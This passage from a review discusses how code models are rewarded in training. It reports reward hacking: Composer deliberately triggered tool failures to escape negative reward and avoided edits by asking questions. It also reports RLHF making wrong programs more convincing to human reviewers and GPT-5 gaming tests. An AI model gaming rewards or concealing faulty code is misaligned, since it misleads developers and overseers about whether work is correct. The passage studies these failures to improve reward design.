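The number of issues an analyser reported fell by about a third, with little sign that the code became safer or easier to read. The models did not necessarily cheat, since they may have fixed real but minor problems that hardly affect security or readability.

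The effect on passing tests was inconsistent. On HumanEval+, a set of short problems that the models have probably seen in training, the 31B model's score fell from 94.0% to 88.3% and the 26B model's rose from 86.4% to 92.9%. On programming contests held after July 1, 2026, neither model's score changed significantly. Kadam trained no copy on tests alone, so this experiment can't show how doing so would affect quality.

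The same gap appears in other work that Kadam reviews. In one user study, reviewers rejected 55% of revisions that a security analyser had approved. Another analysis found that earlier security training methods often led to a 14–54% reduction in the share of code that was both safe and correct.

### Ways to prevent empty or broken fixes

Researchers have tried to design security rewards that a model can't earn by breaking the code. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) uses a separate model to look for vulnerabilities and includes no tests in its reward. A second part of the reward compares each answer with what the model being trained would have written before this training. Large changes in length reduce the reward, and a secure answer earns full reward only if it also keeps the structure of the earlier one.

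When the researchers removed the vulnerability part of the reward, the code became much less safe and its functionality recovered, so the security reward had apparently reduced functionality despite the safeguards. Rewarding the model for keeping the old structure can also make code harder to maintain. If the original answer repeats the same check in ten places, a tidier answer with one shared check could lose reward for departing from it.

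A secure program may differ from an insecure one in only a few words, but GRPO also gives the reward for an ownership check to all the unrelated lines around it. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) has a teacher model mark the parts of the code that make it secure, and adds a fixed bonus to those parts only. In the invoice function, the bonus would go to the two lines that refuse a caller who isn't the owner. Code that contains known types of vulnerability also gets a penalty that depends on their number and severity.

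Removing the reinforcement learning phase lowered the share of code that both worked and was secure, so the phase improved security without reducing function. But the teacher can reward only the safeguards it detects. In a project where another layer already checks ownership, the teacher might also reward a needless second check.

The small *SecureCodeRL* pilot provides little evidence about costs the grader does not see. Its trained model was the only variant that passed any tests without triggering Bandit warnings, but the untrained models' code triggered none either, so the security reward had no warnings to reduce.

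### Ranking the solutions that pass

A reviewer can compare whole solutions instead of looking for specific flaws as a detector does. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) uses an AI agent as the reviewer during training. The agent inspects the attempts that passed the tests, can run further checks, and ranks the attempts by quality. It may declare a tie if the evidence is unclear. Training then gives less credit to the worse attempts and scales up the credit of all passing attempts to keep the total the same.

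In the earlier example, six of eight attempts at the invoice function pass, and each of the six has an advantage of +0.58. Suppose the grader ranks the two that use the company's payment setting above the four with the typed "30", and training halves the credit of those four. The six advantages are then scaled so that they still total about 3.5. The two attempts that use the setting get +0.87 each and the other four get +0.44 each, so training now reinforces using the setting more than typing "30".

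Compared with a plain pass-or-fail reward, this method improved pass rates in the later stages of training on DeepSWE, a benchmark of tasks in real projects. It also made training more stable, and the agent needed fewer steps and less text. In this case, rewarding quality did not reduce test performance and may have helped the agent solve tasks.

The ranking helps only when the attempts differ in the relevant way. If all eight attempts have the typed "30", none is better on that point. If all eight pass, their advantages are all zero, so scaling them changes nothing. The grader can also be wrong. The researchers assessed code quality with a separate blinded evaluation, which is a better check than the grader's own rankings, but a rubric applied to finished code still can't measure how much work the next change will take.

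### When the grader can be persuaded

Human judgement may not catch what tests miss, because a model can learn to satisfy the human instead of doing the task correctly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) showed this with models that are now old, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward is meant to reflect what people approve of.

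In the programming part of the study, people judged whether a model's solutions to problems from APPS, the collection behind APPS+, were correct. They had at most about ten minutes per solution. The training did not make the model's programs more likely to be correct, but people approved them more often, and the rate at which they accepted wrong programs rose by 18.3 percentage points. This is concealment in the sense of the previous section, although nobody had trained the model to deceive.

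The researchers also trained a model with a reward for passing all of a problem's tests. Correctness increased, while approval rose only slightly or fell. They conclude that the misleading effect came from flaws in the original reward, and that the more accurate reward had fewer side effects. This result favours tests over hurried human judgement for checking whether a program works. It doesn't show that tests protect properties they don't measure, such as readability.

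Later work has found the same weakness in automatic graders. When Kadam had models repeatedly revise their code to satisfy an analyser, the revised code had about half as many reported issues as code chosen as the best of several attempts. But a language model that judged readability scored the revised code lower for all four models tested. Models also game tests directly. GPT-5 did so in 76% of tasks on a benchmark, cited by Kadam, that was built to detect this.

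Language models used as judges tend to prefer longer answers. In work that Kadam cites, rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from training on human feedback. A model trained on a judge's readability scores might therefore learn to add comments and explanations whether or not they make the code easier to change. Kadam found no coding study that controls for this bias.

### Letting the grader see what happens next

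People may judge better if they know how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang et al., 2025) tested this with AI systems that advise users. In ordinary RLHF, people rate advice as soon as they get it, so confident but bad advice can score well. In RLHS, they instead rate it after seeing a simulation of what following it would lead to.

This training left users significantly better off than training on immediate ratings, both in three simulated consultancy tasks and in experiments with people. Users also remained satisfied with the system, and the benefit carried over to tasks outside the training. The result supports the idea that a longer grading window can correct a bad incentive, but the tasks involved advice, so the experiments did not measure the effect on code or test scores.

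A grader could sometimes test code against a later event instead of imagining the result. For example, it could change the company's payment setting to 14 days and check whether the due date changes too, which would expose the hard-coded "30". But someone has to think of testing that change first. Liang and colleagues concede that a simple simulation may fail when the consequences unfold over many stages, as they do when several teams build on the same code for years.

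*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the code editor company Cursor uses the behaviour of real users to train Composer, its own coding model. Cursor releases a version to users, turns their reactions into rewards, updates the model, and runs benchmarks to check that the new version isn't worse. It can then release that version and repeat the cycle, which takes about five hours.

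Cursor compared versions of the model by giving them to different users. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, and Cursor measured them itself without giving starting values or margins of error. The faster responses could explain some of the drop in complaints. Cursor reports no change in test scores, although its benchmark check should stop a version that gets much worse.

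The model found at least two ways to game this reward:

- Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model had made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make such requests on purpose when it was likely to fail, because it then avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.
- Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made. Composer learned to ask the user questions instead of attempting risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits began to fall sharply, and Cursor changed the reward after noticing this in its monitoring.

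Jackson and colleagues also mention the risk that a model splits code into artificially small functions to improve a complexity score. A model could improve its erosion score in SlopCodeBench this way, because that score counts only functions above a certain complexity.

They argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are involved, because users notice when the model stops being useful. That is true of the two cases above, where people didn't get the code they wanted, but less true of latent defects. Suppose Composer stops the invoice function from crashing on drafts by leaving the due date blank. The developer sees no error, doesn't complain and keeps the edit, so all the signals are good.

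The feedback also arrives within about an hour of an edit, which is much longer than a test run and long enough for a developer to notice that the code doesn't do what she wanted. But another customer is unlikely to try a different invoice number in that hour, and the company is unlikely to change its payment term. Even a longer window wouldn't make persistence a good measure of security, because vulnerable lines can stay in a project for years. Cursor expects agents to work for hours before a user returns, so its feedback would be rarer but would be based on finished work.

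### What developers report about their own rewards

Most research on rewards for code generation still bases the reward on whether the code works, according to the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026). The survey advises developers to keep functional correctness central and to use preferences only for secondary goals, where possible only for code that passes. The combined reward tested by Yao and colleagues is less strict, because clean code can earn part of it without passing any tests.

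Some developers are improving the tests rather than adding new qualities to the reward. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), an AI judge checks whether each training task has clear instructions and whether its tests match them. Tasks that the model never solved were much more often of poor quality. Training an internal version of Qwen on the tasks that passed this check consistently improved its results on software engineering benchmarks. The filter should remove tasks like the pylint one, where correct code fails because it uses a different function name. Grading still doesn't cover security or maintenance unless the instructions and tests already do.

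Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further training on code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's performance on complete coding tasks. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor added feedback aimed at specific parts of the model's behaviour. According to Pulse 2.0's article *Cursor*, the company applied this method to coding style and communication. So at least one developer trains for some of what maintainers look for, though the article does not report how much the code improved.

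Composer 2.5 also trained on tasks in which an agent removed a feature from a working project and the model had to reimplement it, with test results as the reward. SusVibes builds its tasks in a similar way but adds security tests. Without such tests, a password check that reveals which accounts exist would earn the same reward as a safe one, unless another part of the training penalised it.
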